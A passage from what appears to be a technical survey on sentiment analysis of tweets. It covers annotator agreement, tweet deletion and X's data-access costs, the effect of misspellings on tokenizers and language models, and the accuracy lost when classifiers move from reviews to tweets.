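Human labels aren't perfect either, and Mozetič and colleagues provide the best evidence on how far to trust them. They collected 1.6 million human-labelled tweets in 13 European languages and had about 15% of them labelled twice, either by two people or by the same person. The 103,034 English tweets came from a random 1% sample of public tweets, so they weren't selected by topic popularity or with a lexicon.

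| English tweets labelled twice | Same label | Opposite labels (positive and negative) |
|---|---|---|
| By two different annotators (12,214 tweets) | 67.5% | 3.4% |
| By the same annotator (3,392 tweets) | 78.2% | 2.7% |

Two people labelling the same tweets disagreed on about a third of them, and one person labelling the same tweet twice chose a different label more than a fifth of the time. About nine in ten of the disagreements between two people were over whether the tweet was neutral.

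Mozetič and colleagues argue that agreement between annotators approximates an upper limit on how well a classifier can do. They measure both with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Their version counts a disagreement between positive and negative as four times as serious as one between either of them and neutral.

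For English, agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.613. The classifier reached 0.516 after training on about 90,000 tweets and was still improving. On Polish it stopped improving at 0.536, just below the annotators' 0.571. But on English tweets about companies in the Dow Jones index, it scored slightly higher than the annotators' 0.438, so annotator agreement is not a strict limit on a classifier's score.

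A simple calculation shows why a classifier can pass it. Suppose that every tweet has one correct label, and that an annotator finds it with probability p and otherwise picks one of the two wrong labels at random. Two annotators agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake:

probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)² ÷ 2

If two annotators agree on 67.5% of tweets, the probability p that an annotator picks the correct label is about 0.81. A perfect classifier would then match a single annotator on 81% of tweets, well above the rate at which two annotators agree. It would match the majority label of five such annotators on about 98% of tweets.

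The real ceiling on SemEval must be lower than that, because the calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If they did, only about 4% of tweets would fail to get a majority from five workers. The SemEval organisers reported losing about half, so annotators evidently disagree about the same tweets.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found the same pattern in political texts. They took the classification tasks of 14 published studies and gave identical instructions to 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and three careful human coders (themselves). When the careful coders disagreed about a text, the models and the crowd workers disagreed more too. Clearer instructions raised agreement, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from ambiguous texts and rules. The crowd workers also matched the careful coders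 less often than the models did. The tasks were all yes-or-no questions about politics, so the effects may differ in size for tweet sentiment. But the crowd workers' weaker match with the careful coders casts some doubt on the SemEval labels, which all come from crowd workers.

Newer tweet sets show similar levels of agreement in other languages. In *NEPSEE* (2026), a Nepali benchmark, two annotators used a five-point scale and chose the same grade for 49.5% of sentences and opposite sentiments for only 2.4%. One annotator called 45% of the sentences neutral and the other 29.5%, so they seem to have differed mainly in how much feeling a sentence needs to count as non-neutral. In *Mawqif-XT* (2026), an Arabic tweet set, all three annotators agreed on the sentiment of 54% of the tweets, and the disagreements again mainly involved the neutral label.

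Teams handled disagreements between annotators differently. *NEPSEE* removed the 1,704 sentences that its two annotators disagreed on labelling as positive, negative or neutral, roughly a third of those both had labelled. *Exa-PSD* (2026), a set of 12,000 Persian tweets, kept only tweets that three annotators had put in the same class. *Mawqif-XT* kept its disputed tweets and had a fourth annotator decide the label.

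Removing disputed tweets gives cleaner labels but an easier test. It may also hide some of the effect of errors. If misspellings and missing words make a tweet harder to read, annotators are more likely to disagree about it, and it is more likely to be removed from the test set. This is again an inference, since the SemEval organisers did not report how noisy the discarded tweets were. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes a labelling scheme for tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, that would help to check it. Besides positive, negative and neutral, annotators could choose "mixed" for tweets with both kinds of sentiment, or "indeterminate" for tweets that were unintelligible, in an unknown language or impossible to classify with confidence.

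### Deleted tweets and access to new ones

Two researchers who use the same SemEval set may not have the same tweets. To comply with Twitter's terms, the organisers released each tweet's label and ID number, with a script for downloading the text from Twitter. People delete tweets, so the later a team ran the script, the fewer it could get. Rosenthal and colleagues report that in 2014 teams recovered between 5,215 and all 10,882 of the training tweets, with an average of nearly 9,000. The missing data doesn't seem to have affected the ranking much, since the top two teams on whole-message sentiment trained on fewer than 8,500 tweets. For the 2017 test set, the organisers supplied the text itself to keep the evaluation fair.

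*A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (2017) measured how many tweets disappear by re-downloading 30 datasets from 2012 to 2016. By 2016, up to 30% of the tweets had disappeared within four years, but the remaining text was still largely representative of the original. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) tracked samples of tweet IDs over five years and fitted a decay curve that levels off with 46% of tweets still available.

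If the remaining tweets resemble the lost ones, the loss only makes a large test set smaller. Losses matter more in small sets. Losing 30% of the 86 sarcastic tweets would leave about 60, and each would account for about 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. A score on the remaining tweets also isn't strictly comparable with a published score on the full set.

Collecting new tweets has also become harder. Twitter, now called X, has limited the sharing of tweets for years. GWU Libraries' *Implications of changes in Twitter's Developer Policy* (2017) quotes a cap of 1.5 million tweet IDs per recipient in 30 days. The current rules keep that cap, except for non-commercial academic research. X's *Restricted use cases* also lets people share up to 50,000 full posts per recipient per day, but not publicly. A downloadable dataset may therefore contain IDs but not text.

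Price is the newer obstacle. X charges $0.005 for each post that a program reads, with a cap of 3 million posts a month on this kind of plan. Downloading the 12,284 test tweets of 2017 again would cost about $61, which most researchers can afford. Three million tweets, on the scale of the "millions" that the SemEval organisers started from, would cost $15,000. NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter*, a Brazilian laboratory's assessment of research access, gives $5,000 a month for up to a million posts under an earlier plan, the same price per post. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), a field experiment on Twitter, needed follower lists, which had once been free, and found that X now advertises them only in a plan starting at $42,000 a month.

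X's *Developer Agreement* also prohibits using X data to train machine-learning models, except for Grok, the chatbot of X's sister company xAI. Read literally, this covers a sentiment classifier trained on tweets. The same guidelines list academic research on public conversation trends as valid. Testing a finished classifier is also not training, so a new test set may be easier to justify than a new training set.

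As a result, researchers keep using old tweets. *Exa-PSD* came out in 2026, but its tweets date from before the changes in access. The newest SemEval tweets are from January 2017, when the limit was still 140 characters. Researchers therefore cannot use these sets to test how classifiers handle slang and spellings that appeared after these tweets.

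## How a misspelling changes what a classifier reads

Most readers who saw "the plot was terrble" in a post would immediately take the last word for "terrible". The misspelling's effect on a classifier depends on how the classifier turns letters into numbers, and each family of classifiers does that differently.

A lexicon classifier looks up "terrble" in its list, finds no entry and adds nothing to the total. If no other word in the sentence expresses an opinion, the score is zero and the label is neutral. On a test with no neutral label, such as SST-2, the program's tie-breaking rule decides the answer.

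A word-count classifier has a learned weight for every word in its training vocabulary, plus a constant called the bias:

score = sum of the word weights + bias

A score above zero means positive and a score below zero means negative. The weights in this example are invented:

| Term | "the plot was terrible" | "the plot was terrble" |
|---|---|---|
| the, was | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| plot | −0.2 | −0.2 |
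| terrible | −2.4 | no weight |
| bias | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Score | −2.1 | +0.3 |

The usual formula for converting such a score into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score), gives an 11% chance of a positive label for the correct spelling and 57% for the misspelling. The misspelled sentence contains nothing favourable, so its label is determined by the bias, which partly reflects which label was more common in the training data. A three-way classifier trained on tweets would probably shift towards neutral instead.

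A misspelling such as "terrble" gets its own weight if it appears often enough in training. Something similar happens with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. Sperduti and Moreo's survey of misspellings describes a study in which vectors trained on Reddit and Twitter posts captured spelling variants to some extent, although they weren't designed to. The vectors did better on deliberate forms such as "goooood" than on accidental ones, which occur more haphazardly.

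### Breaking a word into pieces

Language models use a subword tokenizer to split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, called tokens, instead of relying on a list of opinion words or a fixed list of whole words. Common words usually have their own token, and the tokenizer builds rarer ones from parts. BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, takes the longest piece that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches what is left. It splits "communicates" into "communicate" and "##s", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. This split loses little meaning, because "communicate" means nearly the same thing as "communicates".

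A misspelling can make WordPiece, BERT's tokenizer, split a word into pieces unrelated to its meaning. In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) replaced 5% of the characters in a review sentence with neighbouring keys, producing "that loves 8ts characters abd communicates something rathee beautiful about human natuee". WordPiece split "rathee" into "rat" and "##hee", and "natuee" into "nat", "##ue" and "##e". Kumar et al. argue that no combination of the last three pieces can approximate "nature", and that this is why BERT's sentiment scores fell as they added errors.

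The example shows the mechanism but not a flipped label, since both opinion words, "loves" and "beautiful", came through intact. A better test of the argument is whether a different tokenizer would do less damage, and the team tried two. One split the text only at spaces, and the other cut words into strings of up to six characters. The task was sentence similarity, scored by the correlation between the model's ratings of sentence pairs and people's ratings.

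| Tokenizer | Clean text | 5% of characters replaced | 10% replaced | 15% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Split at spaces | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Character strings | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

WordPiece did best at every error rate. (At 20% the paper gives two different scores for it, 0.39 and 0.29.) The alternatives were already far behind on clean text because Kumar and colleagues did not retrain BERT for them. They fed the new pieces to a model whose vocabulary came from WordPiece. Any piece missing from that vocabulary became the same "unknown" marker, so "natuee" and "dirsctioje" were identical to the model. The experiment shows that replacing the tokenizer of a finished model is a bad idea, but not whether a model trained with another tokenizer from the start would handle typos better.

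Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that replacing one random character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7. They also report that character errors disturb the tokens six to ten times as much as deleted words when both occur at a rate of 10%. This ratio is larger than for single edits partly because replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵), while deleting 10% of words affects only 10% of them.

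Models that share a tokenizer also lost accuracy at more similar rates under character errors than models with different tokenizers, which suggests that the tokenizer matters. However, deleting a word shifted the model's representation of the sentence about three times as far as misspelling one when both errors disturbed the same number of tokens, so the tokens from a misspelled word still carry much of its information.

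### How a model recovers the word

A language model may be able to recover the intended word from "nat", "##ue" and "##e", because its layers combine each token with the others around it. Researchers have looked inside models to see whether this happens.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 stores as single tokens and broke them up, either by splitting them, so that "cats" became "ca" and "ts", or by adding a typo that swapped, deleted or inserted a letter. At each layer, they checked which vocabulary entry lay closest to the model's internal vector for the last piece. At the best layer, the closest entry was the original word for more than 80% of the split words and about 40% of the words with typos. Of the words with typos, 66% matched in at least one layer.

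This test is stricter than sentiment classification requires, because a model that places "terrble" nearest to "awful" fails it but would still get the label right.

The text around the word seems to help less than one might expect. Kaplan and colleagues found only slightly lower rates without it. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of words given to three newer Llama models, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and blanked out some or all of the surrounding words. With a quarter of the inner letters scrambled, the final internal vector was almost the same as for the correct spelling. With all of them scrambled, the similarity was only about 0.5, where 1 means identical. Blanking out the whole context changed little. But every word tested had at least ten letters, so even a badly scrambled word still contained many clues. Context may matter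 more for short words like "bad" and "sucks", which contain far fewer.

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, attribute a larger role to context. They asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", using only questions that each model could answer when the spelling was correct. They then inserted a stray character into the most important word of the definition, changing "young" to "youneg", for example, which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the smallest of Google's Gemma 2 models, but only to 95% for the largest.

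They then switched off the 0.5% of the model's neurons that responded most strongly to typos. In the smallest model, accuracy on the misspelled questions fell further, from 86% to 73%. Accuracy on the clean questions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do more than correct spelling. Many of them sit in the middle layers, where earlier research had found models combining information from the wider sentence. This is only indirect evidence for the role of context, and I give more weight to the experiments that removed the context and found little change.

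### Exposure to misspellings in training

Language models also learn frequent misspellings as words, because their training text includes a great deal of informal writing. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokenizer built from web text is more likely to include "teh" as a single token than one built from edited text. By the same reasoning, "suxx" is more likely to be a single token than a one-off slip like "terrble".

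Training classifiers on misspelled text has mixed results. Tao and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models further, once on clean text and once with random character errors mixed in, and tested them on SST-2. With 10% of the characters wrong, the larger model (7 billion parameters) scored 88% after training on errors and 83% after training on clean text. With 30% wrong, the scores were 74% and 55%. Training on errors did not lower its accuracy on clean sentences. The smaller model (1.5 billion) did worse after training on errors at every error rate up to 20%, and its accuracy on clean text fell from 90% to 87%. It improved only at 30%, when most words are damaged.

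*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes another kind of exposure, which varies how the tokenizer splits words during pretraining. With this training, a small model's accuracy on questions with keyboard errors rose from 0.29 to 0.41, but it fell from 0.43 to 0.35 on colloquial wording and from 0.38 to 0.27 on abbreviations. Each set appears to have about 40 questions, so these changes amount to three to five answers each. If they hold up, they suggest a trade-off that matters for tweets, which contain more abbreviations and slang than keyboard errors.

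Misspellings only slightly reduce the performance of large recent models on some tests. In *LiteToken* (2026), the tokenizer misleadingly splits "asssembly" into "ass" and "sembly". Such errors lowered the question-answering performance of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models by only 1.78% (8 billion parameters) and 0.98% (32 billion).

### Reading words with their letters scrambled

Many typos would not affect a model that ignored the order of letters, but the model would also treat "form" and "from" as the same word. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) studied how much merging words in this way would matter. (Typoglycemia is the popular name for people's ability to read words with jumbled inner letters.) They put the inner letters of each word in alphabetical order, which turns "terrible" into "tbeilrre". In a harsher version, they sorted the first and last letters too.

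Of the 1.09 million distinct word forms in the British National Corpus, only 1,372 became identical to another word when the inner letters were sorted, and only 13,904 did when all the letters were sorted. Sperduti and Moreo then blanked out these words in sentences that contained them and had BERT choose between the candidates. It chose correctly in about 97% of cases for both kinds of sorting. This result is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the more common word would also work well for a pair like "from" and "form", and they do not report how that rule would score. BERT did badly on some pairs of about equally common words, choosing "spectre" over "sceptre" in only 39% of the sentences where "spectre" was correct. The surrounding words were also spelled correctly, which is often not true of tweets.

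Finally, they trained three small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia, one on ordinary text and two on sorted text, and scored them on the GLUE tasks, which include SST-2.

| Training text | SST-2, 0.5 million steps | SST-2, 2 million steps | GLUE average, 0.5 million steps | GLUE average, 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.847 | not trained | 0.712 | not trained |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.785 | 0.842 | 0.675 | 0.709 |
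| All letters sorted | 0.858 | 0.844 | 0.694 | 0.694 |

The models trained on sorted text eventually matched the ordinary model on sentiment. The one trained on sorted inner letters needed three times as much training to do so, scoring 0.846 after 1.5 million steps, and the ordinary model might also have improved with the extra steps. Letter order therefore seems to matter little for SST-2.

That does not make an ordinary BERT robust to typos. Sorting always turns "terrible" into "tbeilrre", so the model can learn the new form as it would any other word. As the paper points out, the sorted form is to the model an arbitrary new token rather than a damaged version of a familiar one. Real typos are inconsistent. Sorting would turn "terirble", where two inner letters have changed places, into the same form as "terrible", but "terrble" has lost a letter and would produce a different form.

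### Models that read characters or bytes

The other approach is to do without the tokenizer. *CharacterBERT* (2020) builds a vector for each word from its characters, so "terrble" and "terrible" start from nearly the same input. It matched or beat BERT on medical text and was more robust to misspellings, but it was slower to pretrain. Google's CANINE takes characters as input, and its ByT5 takes bytes. An English letter is one byte, so the missing "i" in "terrble" removes one byte of eight and leaves the rest unchanged.

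Tao's team trained CANINE and three subword models, including BERT, on sentence similarity with the same recipe, which makes the comparison fairer than the tokenizer swap. When 10% of the characters were wrong, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. All four kept 85% to 90% when words were deleted instead, so CANINE's advantage was specific to spelling errors. This comparison comes closest to isolating the tokenizer's effect, but it covers similarity rather than sentiment, and CANINE differs from BERT in more than its input.

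The best evidence on sentiment itself comes from *Charformer* (Tay, Tran and colleagues, 2021). The Charformer model takes in bytes and learns how to group them. The paper compares it with the usual subword version of T5, a Google language model, and with a version of T5 that works on bytes. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The two comment sets contain posts by internet users, and the task is to spot toxic ones.

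| Test | Subword T5 | Byte-level T5 | Charformer, same size | Charformer, deeper version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 91.5 |
| IMDb | 94.2 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 94.4 |
| Civil Comments | 81.2 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Wiki Comments | 91.5 | 93.2 | 92.7 | 93.5 |

Byte-level models scored one to three points lower than subword models on clean film reviews, except for the deeper Charformer on IMDb, and one to two points higher on user comments. One would expect this pattern if spelling were the cause. But the subword scores on the comments come from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain some of the gain.

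In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) found that their model also outperformed mT5, its subword counterpart, at answering questions about tweets. It scored 11 points higher at the smallest size and 1 point higher at the largest. It also did better at every size on summarising news articles, which are well spelled, so its lead on tweets need not come from handling errors.

Altıntaş's team isolated the tokenizer's effect more thoroughly by training 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers. On simple factual questions with English spelling and grammar errors, the model with ByT5's byte-level input lost 4% of its accuracy, compared with 11% on average. Its advantage was much smaller on a broader set of English errors that included typos, spacing mistakes and scanning errors. There it lost 14%, compared with 15% on average, and three subword tokenizers did better.

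Byte-level models also need more computation. Xue's team found that mT5's tokenizer packs an average of 4.1 bytes into a token. The computation in a language model's attention step grows with the square of the sequence length, so that step takes about 17 times as much computation when the same text is split into bytes. According to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), byte-level models still consistently struggle to match subword models in training efficiency and in performance on later tasks. Correcting the spelling before a subword model gets the text takes less computation, but *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost* (2022) reports that a word corrector placed in front of BERT lowered its score on the SST film reviews by 0.5 to 2.0 points.

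### Why short texts suffer more

"The plot was terrble" has only one opinion word. A longer review might also call the acting wooden and the ending dull, and those words would still point to the right label. Suppose a text has k opinion words, all pointing the same way, and that an error spoils each one independently with probability q. The probability of losing them all is

q × q × … × q = q^k

If each opinion word in a text has an independent 20% chance of being misspelled so that the classifier can't recognize it, the classifier misses every opinion word in 20% of texts that contain one, 4% of texts that contain two, and 0.8% of texts that contain three. The chance for each word is lower with a large language model than with a lexicon, even on the same tweets, because the language model recognizes more misspelled words.

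Sperduti and Moreo's survey describes an early experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues (2007) damaged up to 40% of the words in news articles and newsgroup posts. Word-count classifiers still sorted the texts by topic almost as well as before, probably because of this kind of redundancy. A long article contains many words that indicate its topic, and most of the damaged words were uninformative.

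In Kumar's experiments, BERT's performance dropped more on long IMDb reviews than on short SST-2 sentences, the opposite of what the formula predicts. This may be because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and misspelled words take up more of them. The sample sentence about "human natuee" went from 13 tokens to 17. At that rate, a long review would lose about a quarter of the text that used to fit. Long reviews also tend to contain mixed opinions, so losing a few words can change the predicted sentiment.

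Losing a single word can be enough to lose a text, although the formula assumes that this happens only when every opinion word is lost. In the SST-2 sentence about the film that "doesn't care about cleverness", losing "doesn't" would reverse the meaning even if every opinion word stayed intact.

Errors are also not independent, for several reasons. According to the survey, people repeat their own errors. Someone who writes "terible" three times in a post has made one mistake, so the chance of losing all three words is q, not q³. Writers also differ in how many errors they make. Suppose half of them lose 35% of their opinion words to errors and the other half lose 5%. The average is still 20%, but the chance of losing all three words is (0.35³ + 0.05³) ÷ 2, or about 2.2%, nearly three times the 0.8% that the simple formula gives. Almost all of those losses occur in posts by the error-prone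 half.

People deliberately stretch words like "goooood" because those words carry the opinion, so opinion words are more likely than others to have an unusual spelling. If the classifier has learned the stretched form, the spelling is extra evidence of feeling.

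## Classifiers trained on reviews and tested on tweets

A classifier trained on film reviews may encounter unfamiliar spellings such as "goooood" in tweets, but it will also encounter unfamiliar topics such as football scores, concert dates and politicians. Experiments that train on reviews and test on tweets measure the combined effect of these differences, but some include enough other comparisons to estimate roughly how much of the lost accuracy is unrelated to spelling.

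### From films to products, restaurants and tweets

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained five classifiers on 3,400 IMDb reviews. They tested the classifiers on 488 other IMDb reviews, tweets from SemEval-2017, Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews from six categories, including appliances, gift cards and software.

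The table gives the accuracy of five classifiers in per cent. The support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes use word counts. The Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that reads words in order and is trained from scratch. ELMo is an early pretrained language model that builds its word vectors from characters. The fifth classifier is a fine-tuned BERT.

| Classifier | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Tweets |
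|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 85.1 | 81.8 | 74.7 | 61.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.4 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 64.6 |
| Bi-LSTM | 80.4 | 78.0 | 65.9 | 55.3 |
| ELMo | 82.4 | 82.0 | 79.1 | 69.5 |
| BERT | 90.2 | 85.3 | 80.0 | 79.3 |

BERT scored 10.9 points lower on tweets than on IMDb film reviews. It also lost 10.2 points on Amazon reviews of gift cards and software, which are much closer in style to film reviews. The similar drop suggests that slang and misspellings don't explain all of the loss on tweets.

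The other classifiers did worse on tweets than on Amazon reviews, by 13.5 points for the SVM, 10.6 for the Bi-LSTM and 9.6 for ELMo, but only 2.3 for naive Bayes. Unfamiliar word forms probably explain part of this gap. A word-count classifier has no weight for a word that never appeared in its 3,400 training reviews, while BERT can often infer something from the word's pieces. However, a word can be missing because it is misspelled or because people rarely use it about films. ELMo's result suggests that spelling is not the whole explanation. The model works from characters, so it should cope fairly well with misspellings, yet it lost 12.9 points on tweets compared with 3.3 on Amazon reviews.

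The IMDb test set has only 488 reviews, so BERT's 90.2% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way. The paper does not state what happened to the neutral tweets, but the team must have removed most or all of them. SemEval's test sets are 36% to 50% neutral, so a classifier with only two labels could get at most about 64% right if the neutral tweets had stayed in, and BERT scored 79.3%.

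### Reviews rewritten to reverse the opinion

Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether the losses occur because classifiers learn facts about film reviews that are useless elsewhere. Their word-count classifiers had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror", "script" and "minutes" as signs of a negative one, although none of these words expresses an opinion.

To break these associations, they paid crowd workers 65 cents a review to reverse its opinion while changing as little as possible. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Because "horror" then appears in both a review and its rewritten version, under opposite labels, a classifier trained on both learns to ignore it. They then trained on 1,700 original reviews and their 1,700 rewrites, which kept the total at 3,400.

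| Classifier | Tweets, original reviews only | Tweets, half the reviews rewritten | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 61.2 | 66.5 | 5.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 64.6 | 73.9 | 9.3 |
| Bi-LSTM | 55.3 | 68.7 | 13.4 |
| ELMo | 69.5 | 70.0 | 0.5 |
| BERT | 79.3 | 82.9 | 3.6 |

The rewritten texts were still film reviews, so they could hardly have taught the classifiers much about Twitter slang. Most of the accuracy they recovered must have been lost for other reasons. BERT gained about as much on Yelp (4.1 points) and a little more on Amazon (5.1 points), as one would expect if the rewriting fixed a general problem.

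BERT's gap between IMDb and tweets shrank from 10.9 points to 5.6, though 1.7 points of the reduction came from a lower score on IMDb. The SVM's gap shrank by slightly more points, from 23.9 to 17.2, but by a smaller proportion. The remaining gaps include the effects of errors and of every other difference that the rewriting did not change.

### Adding a neutral label

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces BOSS, a benchmark for testing models on unfamiliar kinds of text, and reports a much larger loss. The researchers trained the large version of Google's T5 on 30,000 Amazon reviews from 29 product categories, with three labels. It scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews and 49.9% on tweets from SemEval-2016. This 41-point drop is nearly four times BERT's loss in the two-label experiment.

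A good part of the difference probably comes from the meaning of "neutral". Yuan and colleagues labelled one-star reviews negative, three-star reviews neutral and five-star reviews positive, and discarded those with two or four stars. Their classifier therefore learned "neutral" from reviews that usually mention something good and something bad, whereas a neutral tweet often just passes on news. Under SemEval's rules, a tweet that is both positive and negative gets the label of the stronger sentiment, so a tweet that resembles a three-star review would often not count as neutral.

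Dropping the two-star and four-star reviews added another difference. It removed the mild opinions from training, but the tweets included plenty of them.

T5's score of 49.9% is also slightly below the 50.1% that a program would have scored by labelling every tweet neutral. BOSS used 20,622 tweets, ten fewer than the full 2016 test set, where half the tweets are neutral. Accuracy alone does not show whether T5 overused the neutral label or found opinions in tweets that merely reported news, and these two failures would have different causes.

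Other results from the same T5 model help to narrow the causes down:

| Test set | Kind of text | Average length in words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 55 | 90.9% |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 229 | 92.7% |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 132 | 89.3% |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 19 | 75.2% |
| SemEval-2016 | Tweets | 20 | 49.9% |
| DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to fool classifiers | 14 | 47.4% |

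The SST sentences are as short as tweets, but T5 scored 25 points higher on them, so length cannot explain the whole drop. The comparison somewhat favors SST, because the team removed its mildly positive and mildly negative sentences. T5 did slightly worse on DynaSent, which does not come from Twitter, than on tweets, so a classifier can fail as badly on other difficult sentences as it does on tweets.

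Yuan and colleagues wanted a hard benchmark and gave priority to the candidate test sets that caused the largest drops. They had only one Twitter candidate, so they did not pick the worst of several, but a large drop was one of their stated reasons for including it. The 41-point drop should therefore not be taken as typical of moving to tweets.

Attempts to fix the problem had little success. Four training methods meant to make models more robust, one of which randomly altered words in the training reviews, left accuracy on tweets between 46% and 50%. A fifth, which combined several models, raised it to 55% but cut accuracy on Amazon reviews from 91% to 51%. A 3-billion-parameter version of T5 trained on all the Amazon reviews reached only 50.9% on tweets.

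The benchmark also measures how similar the datasets are in meaning. It uses a language model to turn every text into a vector, then compares the datasets' average vectors on a scale where 100 means identical. Tweets scored 47.0 against IMDb reviews, and Amazon reviews scored only 36.7. It is plausible that tweets are closer, because SemEval chose popular topics, which include a lot of entertainment. If distance in subject matter were the only cause of lost accuracy, BERT trained on IMDb should have lost less on tweets than on Amazon reviews, but it lost slightly more. The measure is crude and also picks up style, but something specific to tweets, perhaps errors or length, may have contributed to the loss.

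### Confident mistakes on positive tweets

New tweets have no labels to check a classifier against, so a natural safeguard is to trust only its high-confidence predictions. In *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, Schmaltz (2025) tested how well this works with two openly available language models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion parameters) and Mistral's Mixtral (47 billion).

The test set had 4,750 tweets from SemEval-2017, half positive and half negative, with the neutral ones removed. Schmaltz prompted each model to answer Yes or No to whether the text was positive, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to those two words. He also built a second classifier from each model by training a small network, called an adaptor, on film reviews. The adaptor took the model's internal vectors as input and left the model unchanged.

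| Classifier | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on tweets | Share of tweets with confidence of 95% or more | Accuracy on those tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, prompted | 91% | 76% | 96% | 78% |
| Mixtral, prompted | 93% | 67% | 99% | 68% |
| Phi-3.5 with adaptor | 96% | 59% | 9% | 85% |
| Mixtral with adaptor | 97% | 70% | 10% | 87% |

The prompted models' confidence scores were almost useless. Phi-3.5 was at least 95% confident about nearly every tweet, but only 78% of those confident answers were right, compared with 93% on reviews. A user who had tested the model on reviews could not tell from its confidence scores that it was doing much worse on tweets.

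The usual remedy for overconfidence is to rescale a model's confidence to match its accuracy on labelled examples. Schmaltz did this with reviews, but it helped only partly. After rescaling, Phi-3.5 was still at least 95% confident in its predictions for 79% of the tweets, and 84% of those predictions were correct.

The adaptors were more accurate than the prompted models on reviews, but Phi-3.5's adaptor was 17 points worse on tweets. However, the adaptors were confident about only a tenth of the tweets, so a sudden fall in confidence would at least have alerted a user that the text had changed. Schmaltz's own method goes further: it compares each new text with the training reviews and gives no answer when none are similar. With Phi-3.5, it gave an answer for 68% of the reviews and about 1% of the tweets.

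Nearly all the prompted models' mistakes were on positive tweets. Both models got essentially every negative tweet right, but Phi-3.5 recognised only 53% of the positive ones and Mixtral only 35%. Half of the tweets were positive, but Phi-3.5 labelled 27% positive and Mixtral 18%. Estimates of public opinion based on these models would therefore have been much more negative than the labels support.

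Misspellings could produce this pattern. If a model answers "No" whenever it finds no clear praise, it will misclassify a positive tweet when it doesn't recognise "amazin", but still classify a negative tweet correctly when it doesn't recognise "terrble". A simpler explanation is the prompt, which introduced every text, including the tweets, with the words "Here is a movie review". Someone who tweets that they can't wait for Friday's concert is happy, but the message contains no praise for a film. Running the same tweets again with a prompt that calls them tweets would easily distinguish between the two explanations.

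### From tweets to text messages and blogs

The SemEval organisers ran the opposite experiment, taking systems trained on tweets and also testing them on other informal writing. In 2013 the best system, from Canada's National Research Council, scored 69.02 on tweets and 68.46 on text messages. Other leading systems lost a little more, with one falling from 65.27 to 62.15 and another from 63.06 to 62.03. Nakov and colleagues report that systems trained only on the supplied tweets averaged 53.7 on tweets and 50.2 on text messages, although not every team entered both tests.

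These losses are far smaller than those of the classifiers that moved from reviews to tweets. The text messages contain plenty of non-standard spelling (the organisers give the example "wat interview did you go to?"), so a change of source need not cause a large loss when both sources are short and informal. Both sources were also labelled by the same procedure, with the same definition of neutral.

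The next year the organisers added sentences from LiveJournal, a blogging site. The four best systems on the 2014 tweets scored as follows:

| System | 2014 tweets | LiveJournal | Text messages | Tweets marked as sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeamX | 70.96 | 69.44 | 57.36 | 56.50 |
| coooolll | 70.14 | 72.90 | 67.68 | 46.66 |
| RTRGO | 69.95 | 72.20 | 67.51 | 47.09 |
| NRC-Canada | 69.85 | 74.84 | 70.28 | 58.16 |

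Three of the four did better on blog sentences than on the tweets that resembled their training data. Cleaner writing may have helped, since blogs have fewer out-of-vocabulary words than Twitter in Baldwin's counts. The label mix may have helped too, since it affects the SemEval score. About 36% of the LiveJournal sentences were neutral, compared with 58% of the text messages.

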